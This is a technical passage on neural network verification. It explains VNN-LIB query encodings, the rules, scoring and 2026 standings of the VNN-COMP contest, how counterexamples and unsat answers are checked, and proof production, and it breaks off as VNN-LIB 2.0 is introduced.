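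The cersyve benchmark concerns controllers with a safety certificate, a network that marks the states from which a system should remain safe. One of the benchmark's two properties is that the system never leaves the marked region. Checking this involves computing the controller's action, the next state under a model of the system, and the certificate's output for that state. The benchmark combines the controller, the model and the certificate into a single network that takes the current state as input. The query consists of bounds on that state and two inequalities on the outputs.

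These changes let verifiers handle new kinds of property without new parsers, but they also make it hard to judge how much version 1.0 limited the field. Of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, 26 still came with version 1.0 files. That may not mean the old language was enough for most purposes, because authors had spent five years choosing properties that fitted it or changing their networks until the properties fitted, and nobody has a record of the properties that researchers never submitted.

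### Monotonicity with two copies

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. The NN4Sys benchmark includes such properties. For example, a network that estimates how many records match a search should not give a lower estimate when the search becomes broader. This property relates the network's outputs on two different inputs, so a version 1.0 query needs a network that contains two copies of the original.

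The two-neuron network is monotonic in x0. To check this, let d be the amount by which x0 rises. The merged network has inputs x0, d and x1:

```
first copy, at (x0, x1)      second copy, at (x0 + d, x1)
h1 = relu(x0 + x1)           h3 = relu(x0 + d + x1)
h2 = relu(x0 - x1)           h4 = relu(x0 + d - x1)

Y_0 = (h3 - h4) - (h1 - h2)
Y_1 = x0 + d
```

`Y_0` is the change in y. The second output is there because the raised input must also stay within [0, 1], and x0 + d ≤ 1 is a constraint between two inputs. As in LinearizeNN, the network computes the sum so that the query can bound it:

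```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; x0
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; d
(declare-const X_2 Real)   ; x1
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; change in y
(declare-const Y_1 Real)   ; x0 + d

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 1.0))

(assert (<= Y_0 -0.01))
(assert (<= Y_1 1.0))
```

The query checks for a drop of at least 0.01. Checking for any drop at all would need a strict inequality and would be sensitive to rounding.

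The correct answer is unsat. The inputs to h1 and h3 are never negative, so only h2 and h4 need splitting, and three cases cover every input:

- If x0 + d ≤ x1, both h2 and h4 are 0, and the change in y is d.
- If x0 ≤ x1 ≤ x0 + d, only h2 is 0, and the change is x1 − x0.
- If x1 ≤ x0, neither copy depends on x0 any more, and the change is 0.

The change is never negative in any of them. Interval bounds alone come nowhere near this result:

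| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y in the first copy | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y in the second copy | [−2, 3] | [0, 2] |
| change in y | [−4, 4] | [0, 1] |

If the merged ONNX file marked its two halves as copies of the same network, a verifier could reuse bounds from one half in the other. Having computed that y lies in [0, 2] for the first copy, it could use the same range for the second, because both inputs lie in the same square. This would narrow the change in y to [−2, 2]. That range does not prove the property, but reusing bounds saves work before any splitting. The file does not record that the halves are copies, so a verifier would have to infer this from the weights or derive every bound twice. For an ACAS Xu network, the merged file would have 600 ReLU neurons instead of 300. The loss of shared bounds is one of Roy and colleagues' two objections to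 merging networks.

Their other objection is that the verifier no longer checks the file that engineers deploy, which defeats the purpose of keeping the network separate from the query. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the original network at (x0, x1) and at (x0 + d, x1) and comparing the results, but an unsat answer can't be checked this way. If the script that built the merged network had left d out of h4, the verifier's proof would be correct for the merged network but would not establish the intended property of the original.

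## VNN-COMP: how the contest is run and scored

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, had no shared file formats, no common hardware and no winner. Eight teams took part and reported their own results. Brix and colleagues describe it as a stepping stone meant to show what later contests could standardise. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 verifiers themselves, on rented machines, and ranked them with a points system in which one wrong answer cancels out fifteen right ones.

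### How the rules became stricter

Most of the standardisation came in 2021. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, report that tools now had to read ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and that the organisers spent two weeks running all the tools on machines rented from Amazon. Each team could choose a machine with 48 virtual processors or one with a graphics processor and only 8 virtual processors. Both cost about $3 an hour, so teams had the same budget even when they used different hardware. Several developers said their tools would run faster on a machine with both a strong main processor and a strong graphics processor. In 2022 the organisers added a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual processors, and ten of the 13 verifiers used it in 2026. The other three ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and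 no graphics processor.

In 2021, installing a tool often involved a long exchange between the organisers and its team about what had gone wrong. The 2022 contest automated installation. A team entered a link to its code on a website, and the system rented a machine, installed the tool and ran it on the benchmarks the team had picked. Teams could test for free, as often as they liked, on the hardware used for the final evaluation.

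Benchmark proposers set the time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, although the published figures for 2026 list 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for ml4acopf. All the limits together came to 147.5 hours that year. At $3 an hour, a verifier that used all of its time would cost about $440 to run once. Ladner and colleagues have therefore published the evaluation system so that teams can test on their own servers before they submit.

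The scoring changed too. In 2021 the fastest tool on an instance earned two extra points and the second fastest earned one. On ACAS Xu, nnenum and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 instances, but nnenum got 1,910 points and α,β-CROWN got 1,732. The difference came entirely from speed. A violation that a simple search could find was worth one point instead of ten.

The speed bonus made the ranking depend on how the organisers measured start-up time. Some tools need several seconds to load their libraries and connect to the graphics processor, so the organisers subtracted this overhead from the run times. Under one way of measuring the overhead, OVAL, a verifier from Oxford, came third with 582.0 points, just ahead of ERAN with 581.1. Under another, ERAN had 643.4 points and OVAL had 581.8. The organisers awarded third place to both. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 contest dropped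 the bonus and that start-up time now only extends a tool's time limit.

Since 2024 the contest has had a regular track and an extended track, and the entrants vote on which benchmarks go into each. The table shows the first three contests and the two most recent.

| Year | Teams | Scored benchmarks | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | none |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN |
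| 2025 | 8 | 25 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 11 | 30 | α,β-CROWN |

The number of benchmarks has grown much faster than the number of teams. One of the eight teams in 2025 withdrew during the evaluation, leaving seven verifiers in the ranking. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 verifiers because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities entered two each.

### A model from hybrid systems

VNN-COMP took the words sat and unsat from SAT solving, but the website for VNN-COMP (2022) names ARCH-COMP as the model for the contest's organisation and process. ARCH-COMP is a contest for programs that verify hybrid systems, which combine gradual change with sudden switches, such as a heated room where the temperature drifts until the thermostat turns the heating on or off. The website also mentions SV-COMP, a contest for software verifiers. It cites SMT-LIB only as a case where shared formats helped a field advance,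 and does not mention the SAT or SMT contests. The website for VNN-COMP (2025) repeats these passages almost word for word.

ARCH-COMP groups its problems by type of system and problem formulation. The organisers of VNN-COMP expected to do something similar, for example by separating exact methods from approximate ones, or feedforward networks from recurrent ones. The 2020 contest had three categories: fully connected networks with ReLU, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, and convolutional networks. But since 2021 the contest has combined scores from very different networks into a single total, or one total per track. SMT-COMP is closer to the original plan because its divisions have their own winners.

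VNN-COMP kept ARCH-COMP's description of itself as a friendly competition. The 2022 website says that there will be no rankings, but the top of the same page congratulates the first three teams. The statement about rankings was probably left over from 2020. In 2025, VNN-COMP also adopted SV-COMP's practice of having entrants publish short papers about their tools.

The two contests also overlap in subject. Since 2019, ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers, in which the network controls a system and the verifier has to track both over time. A typical VNN-COMP instance, by contrast, concerns a single run of the network.

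### Points and scaling

Under the 2026 rules, a correct sat or unsat answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A timeout, a crash or an answer of unknown earns nothing. The penalty for an incorrect answer was 100 points in 2021 and 2022.

The organisers add up each verifier's points on a benchmark, then scale the totals so that the best verifier gets 100. A verifier with a negative total gets 0. The final score is the sum of these scores over all benchmarks in the track.

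nnenum's result on ACAS Xu shows how this works. It solved 183 of the 186 instances and received one penalty. Three other verifiers solved all 186 and so had 1,860 points each.

```
points = 10 × 183 − 150 × 1   = 1,680
score  = 100 × 1,680 / 1,860  = 90.3
```

NeuralSAT also solved 183 instances but had no penalty, and scored 98.4. The single error therefore lowered nnenum's final score by 8.1 points.

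An error can lower the final score by much less or much more on other benchmarks. The safeNLP benchmark, on sentence classification, has 1,080 instances, and its best total was 10,800 points, so one error there lowers the final score by 1.4 points. The cersyve benchmark has only 12 instances. nnenum solved three and made one error, which gave it −120 points and a score of 0. The value of a correct answer varies for the same reason, and an instance in cersyve is worth 90 times as much as one in safeNLP.

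A verifier's score also depends on its rivals' results. The vision transformer benchmark has 200 instances, and ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all of them as proven. α,β-CROWN proved 123, so it scored 61.5 instead of the 100 it would have scored without ACT. Vibecheck lost 34.7 points for the same reason. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's answers, so all 200 counted as correct. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances for which a standard search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

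### The 2026 standings

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. An overview table in Ladner and colleagues' report lists seven of them under the extended track, but the published scores include those seven benchmarks in the regular track.

| Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
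| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, finished only 65.4 points behind. More than half of that gap came from a benchmark on traffic signs, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck 22. The 14 extra answers were worth 38.9 points. On safeNLP, 14 answers would have been worth 1.3.

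Agate's total of 0 is a poor measure of its methods. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, and the organisers penalise an invalid counterexample like any other wrong answer.

The same three verifiers led the extended track, which had six benchmarks and 245 instances. α,β-CROWN scored the full 600.0, Vibecheck 574.0 and PyRAT 478.0. Only six verifiers scored any points in this track. Four of the six benchmarks were available only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which some entrants could not read.

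### What it is worth to support every benchmark

Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so a verifier gains more from a mediocre result on a new benchmark than from a small improvement on one it already handles well. For example, Bright, which supports a limited set of operators, entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000.5 points and PyRAT scored 995.4. PyRAT earned another 818 points on the other 13 benchmarks and finished third, while Bright finished seventh.

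Bright also placed below NNV and CORA, although it solved more instances than either. SafeNLP accounts for almost a third of all instances in the track but only one twenty-fourth of the available score, so instance counts and final scores can differ a lot. Neither measure is obviously right. Counting instances would give whoever submits the largest benchmark the most influence over the result.

Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours verifiers that support everything. They think this usefully pushes developers to write tools that work on new problems, but they also suspect that it keeps new teams away. In 2022, 18 teams registered and 11 submitted a tool. Part of the work of entering is the operator support described earlier.

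A team with a fast method for one kind of network can therefore win a benchmark without doing well in the contest as a whole. In 2026, nnenum shared first place on two benchmarks and came eleventh overall. In SMT-COMP, by contrast, a specialised solver can win its division.

Equal weights also mean that easy benchmarks count as much as hard ones. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, so that benchmark did not distinguish between them. SuperSimple, which is partly intended to find benchmarks that have become too easy to measure progress, solved 149 of 150 instances of a malware benchmark without any splitting. The SAT Competition and SMT-COMP have rules that limit the number of easy instances. VNN-COMP has no such general rule, though some proposers filter their own benchmarks.

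### When it pays to risk an error

VNN-COMP is more lenient than the older contests, even though it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct answer and none for returning unknown, so answering raises its expected score as long as the chance of an error is below 1 in 16. With the earlier penalty of 100 points, the limit was 1 in 11.

In practice, the break-even error rate is higher for unsat answers, because a wrong one is penalized only if another verifier finds a counterexample. If other verifiers find counterexamples to only half of a verifier's wrong unsat answers, it gains points on average as long as fewer than 1 in 8 of its unsat answers are wrong.

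The losses are also capped, since a benchmark score can't fall below 0. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which reduced its score to 0 on both. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have had about 140 more points and finished ahead of PyRAT. It could have lost more points by failing to support two benchmarks than it did through these 94 errors.

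α,β-CROWN's only penalty was also on SoundnessBench. It solved 59 of the 60 instances, more than anyone else, but the penalty reduced its total to 440 points, and Vibecheck won the benchmark with 53 solved instances and 530 points. The published counts do not distinguish between a wrong answer and a missing counterexample. If it was a wrong answer, the SAT Competition would have disqualified the overall winner. A ranking by errors first, as in SMT-COMP, would have put Vibecheck at the top of the track.

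Such strict rules would be hard to apply fairly in VNN-COMP at present, because unsat answers come without proofs. The organisers might disqualify one verifier for an error that a rival happened to expose, yet miss a larger number of errors in another.

### Tuning and hidden instances

Entrants may prepare separate settings for each benchmark. The leading verifiers combine several methods, each with its own parameters, and the choice of settings can greatly affect results. NNV's developers, for instance, choose between exact and approximate methods based on the size of the networks and inputs in a benchmark. In practice, the rules also allow different settings for each network, because a tool can inspect the network file before choosing its settings.

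Brix and colleagues explain that tuning lets teams show the maximum performance of their tools. This is reasonable if the contest is meant to show what current methods can achieve, but it is less helpful to an engineer with a new network, who has to choose the settings without the developers' knowledge. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its contest version separately and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing its contest results. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, came fourth. SuperSimple is meant to indicate what a user without special expertise can expect, and it solved 46% of the regular track.

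The contest changes the instances after teams have fixed their settings, to limit how far they can tune. Benchmark proposers supply a program that generates random instances. The contest encouraged this in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2022. For an image benchmark, the program might pick different photographs. The networks usually stay the same, so teams can still study them in advance. ACAS Xu has nothing to randomise, and the contest used the same ten properties on the same 45 networks in 2021 and 2026.

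The older contests handle these matters differently:

| | SAT Competition | SMT-COMP | VNN-COMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of problems | mostly entrants, who must each submit 20 instances | public library | entrants and outsiders, who propose whole benchmarks |
| Who selects them | organisers, with a published script | organisers, by random sample | entrants, by vote |
| What entrants do not know | the new instances | which library files the sample includes | the random instances within each known benchmark |
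| Separate settings | hard to prepare for unseen problems | possible for each logic | allowed for each benchmark |

Every SMT file declares a logic, so a solver can choose its settings to suit that logic. In VNN-COMP, tools can choose settings for each benchmark, which is much more specific because a benchmark may contain only one network. Brix and colleagues suggested generating random networks as well as random properties, so that tools would have to choose their settings automatically. Four years later, Ladner and colleagues still list reducing tuning among their ideas for future contests.

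### Who chooses the problems

In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. Since 2022 each team has been able to submit or endorse up to two benchmarks, so companies can contribute problems without entering a verifier. Collins Aerospace, for example, proposed a benchmark of networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last.

The entrants then vote, with one vote per team. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 every benchmark received at least one vote. Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks their own verifiers support. Requiring half the votes prevents one team from deciding the outcome, but it may keep unusual problems out of the main ranking.

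The field is small, so the same people often fill several roles. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also belong to teams that entered. The organisers publish the benchmarks, the results and the scoring scripts, so others can check the ranking, but this does not settle whether the choice of problems was fair.

The clearest case is α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, one of them with colleagues from another university. Those seven contributed 29% of the available score. In the 2025 SAT Competition, one participant could contribute at most 5% of the instances.

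The published scores make it possible to check how much this mattered:

| Verifier | The seven benchmarks | The other 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700.1 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 |

Removing the seven benchmarks would not change the order of the first four verifiers, and Vibecheck scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN on them. But α,β-CROWN led PyRAT by about 38 points per benchmark on those seven and 16 on the rest. The seven may suit methods like α,β-CROWN's, or they may be harder and so separate strong verifiers from weaker ones, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

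## Checking answers: counterexamples, rounding error and proofs

VNN-COMP scores mean little unless the organisers can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a SAT formula, checking a sat answer is easy. A program substitutes the solution into each clause, and every program on every computer gets the same result. But a network's output can vary with the number format, how a program implements each operator, and the order in which it adds numbers.

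If a neuron adds 100,000,000, x and −100,000,000, and x is 1, the exact sum is 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A program that adds from left to right gets 0, while one that cancels the two large numbers first gets 1. Few real networks have such extreme weights, and the differences are usually tiny. But graphics processors often add long sums in a different order from ordinary processors, so an input that only just violates a property on one machine may satisfy it on another.

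### From majority votes to counterexamples

In 2021, the organisers settled disagreements between verifiers about an instance by majority vote, according to Brix and colleagues. A vote can overrule a verifier that has found a real counterexample. Votes are also weak evidence when verifiers share code. For example, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple compute their bounds with the same library, so a mistake in it could lead both to the same wrong answer.

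The organisers replaced the vote in 2022. Since then, a verifier that returns sat has had to supply a counterexample, and in a dispute its answer counts as correct only if the counterexample is valid. A verifier that returns unsat does not have to supply anything.

Counterexample files were supposed to contain both the input and the network's output, but some left out the output or gave a different one from ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers used for checking. The rules did not say whether these counterexamples were valid. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that the organisers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. They also published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.

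Rounding was harder to deal with, because a strict check might reject a good counterexample over a difference in the last digit. Earlier contests therefore allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because, if the tolerance also applies to the inputs, it enlarges the region the verifier was supposed to check and can turn an unsat query into a sat one.

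### The 2026 rule on the small network

For the two-neuron network with both inputs in [0, 1], the query y ≥ 2.00005 is unsat because y never exceeds 2. If the contest allowed an error of 0.0001 in every constraint, the input (1.00004, 1.00004), which lies just outside the square and gives y = 2.00008, would count as a counterexample. It would contradict a verifier's correct proof of the original property.

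Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it and compare the result with the output constraints, first exactly and then with a tolerance of 0.0001. The table shows four possible submissions.

| Query | Input | y | Score for the sat answer | Does it count against unsat answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y ≥ 1.5 | (1, 1) | 2 | full points | yes |
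| y ≥ 2.00005 | (1, 1) | 2 | full points | no |
| y ≥ 2.00005 | (1.00004, 1.00004) | 2.00008 | penalty | no |
| y ≥ 2.00005 | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | penalty | no |

In the second row, the input misses the bound by 0.00005, which is within the tolerance. The sat answer is wrong but earns full points, and so does a correct unsat answer from another verifier. A doubtful counterexample can therefore no longer make a rival lose points. This seems a sensible compromise, since the organisers often cannot tell whether such a near miss comes from a wrong answer or from rounding.

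The tolerance is an absolute number, so how strict it is depends on the size of a network's outputs. Near 5,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so the tolerance is smaller than one rounding step. For outputs around 0.001, it is a tenth of the value.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference result is also rounded and may differ from the exact value. The organisers fixed the software versions to make the check reproducible. But they ran it on the processor of the machine type each team had chosen, so in principle two teams could submit the same borderline input and get different verdicts.

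### What the 2026 penalties show

The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track in 2026, most of them from Agate. This count is a poor measure of how often verifiers reach the wrong conclusion, because a verifier can be right that a property is false and still submit a bad counterexample.

Agate's counterexamples were invalid because of a late bug, and it received no credit for any sat answer in the track. On safeNLP it received 661 penalties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 662 violated properties, so Agate had probably identified nearly all of these violations correctly. The bug does not explain all the penalties, though. On ml4acopf, Agate received 15 penalties on 69 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at least eight of the penalties were for sat answers on properties it had proved.

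On safeNLP, NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties can be for those properties. The other 58 or more must be for false properties, where NeuralSAT either returned unsat, which would be a serious error, or found the violation but submitted an invalid counterexample.

The penalty counts don't include wrong unsat answers that no rival refuted. No verifier found a valid counterexample in four of the 24 regular benchmarks (nn4sys, vggnet16, ViT and yolo), which have 484 instances in total. A program that returned unsat for every instance without opening the network file would have had the top score on all four. Brix and colleagues pointed out this weakness three years earlier and suggested that every benchmark include some violated properties. Some benchmark authors already do this. For example, the α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept instances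 with known counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound verifiers.

The entrants NNV and n2v can also use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that scales to larger networks but gives probabilistic guarantees instead of strict proofs. If a verifier returned unsat on that basis, the contest would score that answer like a proof unless a rival found a counterexample.

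### SAT formulas as networks

Benchmarks with known answers make it possible to catch a solver's errors without relying on other solvers' answers. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 random SAT formulas with three literals per clause, half of them satisfiable. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five times as many clauses as variables. Manino turned each formula into a network with one input per variable and one hidden layer, containing one neuron per clause and two per variable.

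The following construction has the same number of neurons and shows how such an encoding can work:

```
clause neuron:       relu(1 - sum of the clause's literals)
variable neurons:    relu(x) and relu(2*x - 1)

y1 = 1 - (sum of all clause neurons)
y2 = sum over all variables of relu(x) - relu(2*x - 1)
```

A literal has the value x, or 1 − x if negated. When all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause neuron is 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false, so y1 reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output, y2, described earlier, is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1, so the query's conditions are y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

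A verifier that mishandled the second condition could return sat for an unsatisfiable formula. For example, the four clauses over a and b from the section on SAT solving have no solution. But if a and b are both 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1, so all the clause neurons are 0 and y1 is 1. Only y2, which is also 1, shows that this point is not a solution.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable instances, so its penalty must have been for a satisfiable one. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers like these as the ground truth, instead of relying on submitted counterexamples.

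The benchmark tests only a small part of a verifier, because its networks have a single fully connected hidden layer. A verifier could get every formula right and still have a bug in its code for convolution or softmax.

### Hidden counterexamples

An error can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened on the ViT benchmark of vision transformers. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for all the benchmark's instances, and no other entrant found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's method was unsound on these networks because it passed part of the problem to the optimisation program Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even when there was one. In 2026 the contest still had no better way to check ACT's 200 unsat answers on this benchmark than to see whether another entrant found a counterexample.

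*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by training networks with planted counterexamples. These had to be hard to find, because many verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples and attempt a proof only if the search finds none, so an easy counterexample would never test the proof.

For each planted counterexample, they started with a random input, chose a point near the edge of the allowed region around it and assigned that point the wrong label. They then trained the network to meet two conflicting aims. It had to misclassify the chosen point by only a small margin and classify other inputs correctly, including those found by an automated search for mistakes. Fixing one mistake tended to bring back earlier ones, so they also trained on inputs from the previous 300 rounds.

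Finally, they ran much stronger searches, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample these searches found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also added instances without planted counterexamples, so developers could not assume every property was false.

The team tested four verifiers, two of them with two splitting methods and one in two versions. The counts below are calculated from the team's published percentages.

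| Verifier | False properties "proved" | Affected networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with tanh, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
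| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The last two verifiers did not support the vision transformers, so their zero counts cover fewer networks. Across all the verifiers, wrong proofs appeared on only five of the 26 networks. No errors appeared on networks that used only ReLU, without average pooling or attention.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its average. auto_LiRPA, the library that both verifiers used to compute bounds, assumed that the distance between neighbouring blocks equalled the width of a block. That was not true in these networks, and the library produced wrong bounds without any error message. This is exactly the kind of error that a majority vote could turn into an accepted answer. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers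 suspect the connection to Gurobi.

The α,β-CROWN team has since entered versions of SoundnessBench in the contest. Every property in the 2025 version was false, which was stated in the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. The 2026 version again mixed true and false properties. Five verifiers each proved 14 of its 60 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others. Both contest versions leave out average pooling, tanh and transformers, the features that exposed errors in the original study, so they mostly test code that proved reliable there. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN still received penalties on the 2026 version.

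Developers can also look for errors inside the verifier. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every intermediate value lies within the computed bounds. For example, if a bug gave h1 in the two-neuron network the range [0, 1.5], the input (1, 1) would expose it, because h1 is 2 there. This test can find a bug even if the property is true, but it misses errors that appear only at inputs outside the sample.

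### Proofs about real numbers

A verifier without bugs can still give a wrong answer because of rounding in its own calculations. If the true upper bound is slightly above the limit in the property, rounding can move the computed bound below it. Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the verifiers in the first three contests were sound in this respect, and noted that using 32-bit arithmetic for speed makes the problem worse. A verifier can avoid such errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but do not claim this for graphics processors, which PyRAT also uses for large networks.

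Even a verifier that calculates exactly can prove a property that is false for the network as it runs. Most verification methods assume real-number arithmetic, in which the property may be true, as in the earlier example with x1 = 0.000000002.

George and colleagues discuss two studies of this gap. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit numerical error to refute robustness claims. In 2025, Szász and colleagues argued that a method can be sound for the real-valued model without being sound for the floating-point network that people run.

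The practical risk depends on the margin by which a property holds. Differences below 0.000001, like those between the 32-bit helicopter networks and their originals, are unlikely to break a property that holds with a margin of 0.01. But an unsat answer does not include the margin, and branch and bound can stop as soon as its bounds are just tight enough to prove the property. An engineer could check for a margin by verifying a slightly stricter property, for example that y stays below 2.49 instead of 2.5.

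TorchLean can interpret the same network definition with exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so users can state explicitly which arithmetic a theorem covers. It can also check certificates from outside verifiers against this definition instead of trusting the verifiers. However, the proofs do not cover its fast code for graphics processors.

### What a proof of unsat contains

A SAT solver's proof consists mostly of the clauses it learned. For a ReLU network, a proof can consist of a tree of case splits with a short piece of arithmetic for each final case. The arithmetic relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that a set of linear inequalities with no solution can be multiplied by suitable non-negative numbers and added up to give an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used this idea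 to add proofs to Marabou.

The property that y stays above −0.75 in the two-neuron network makes a good example, because interval bounds on the full square could not prove it. The query is y ≤ −0.75. A proof could look like this:

```
h1 is always active:  (x0 >= 0) + (x1 >= 0)  gives  x0 + x1 >= 0

case x0 <= x1, so h2 = 0 and y = x0 + x1
    1 * (x0 >= 0)
    1 * (x1 >= 0)
    1 * (x0 + x1 <= -0.75)      total:  0 <= -0.75

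case x0 >= x1, so y = 2*x1
    2 * (x1 >= 0)
    1 * (2*x1 <= -0.75)         total:  0 <= -0.75
```

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole square, that the formulas for y follow from the network's weights and that the sums are right. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers, so the checker can be much simpler than the verifier. A proof built on the wrong pooling bounds would fail this check, as long as the checker interpreted the pooling operator correctly.

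Rounding can affect the multipliers too. If the verifier wrote 1.999999 instead of 2 in the second case, the x1 terms would not cancel completely, and the total would be 0.000001·x1 ≤ −0.75. This is still impossible because x1 is at least 0. A checker that uses exact fractions can therefore often tolerate small errors by using the known input ranges, but it may fail if the contradiction holds only by a very small margin.

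Proofs can become large because each final case needs its own multipliers. As a rough estimate, an ACAS Xu query with 300 ReLU neurons has about a thousand constraints, so storing one 8-byte number for each takes about 8 kilobytes per case, or about 8 gigabytes for a proof with a million cases. The verifier could instead save only the splits and have the checker recompute the bounds, but then checking could take nearly as long as verification. The choice between DRAT and LRAT in SAT solving is similar.

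Researchers are working on both scaling up proof production and checking the proofs. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues consider verifiers that replace the network with a simpler one. Such verifiers need one proof that the simpler network has the property and another that this result carries over to the original. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, worked with Matthew Dwyer on *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

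### Why the contest does not require proofs

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. One obstacle is that existing proof systems may not fit other entrants' methods. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers depend on a particular base verifier, so they cannot check the answers of most independently developed tools. A contest would need a proof format that many verifiers could write.

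The format would also have to cover more than ReLU. Softmax, sigmoid and sine do not split into a finite number of linear cases, so a proof has to justify the bounds used for each of these functions. Verifiers that process many cases at once on a graphics processor would have to record enough about each case for the checker to check it. Sampling methods, such as SobolBox's, could not produce such proofs.

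Brix and colleagues suggested starting with an extra category that requires or rewards proofs. The SAT Competition also began with special tracks before it made proofs mandatory. An optional category would let VNN-COMP measure the overhead of proofs without excluding most of its current entrants. Even then, a proof like the one above would establish the property only for exact arithmetic, and rounding in the deployed network would need a separate argument.

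## VNN-LIB 2.0

Unlike an SMT-LIB script, a VNN-LIB query depends on a second file, the ONNX network, whose format has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Anyone trying to define exactly what a query means seemed to have two poor choices. They could write a semantics for ONNX into the VNN-LIB standard and revise it with every new opset, or leave the meaning of the network open, as version 1.0 did.

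Version 2.0 avoids both by treating the meaning of the network file as a parameter. Daggitt (2025) introduced the draft in July 2025 in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, describing it as the work of two of his Masters students, with help from the Italian team behind version 1.0. He released the finished standard that December.

### Network theories

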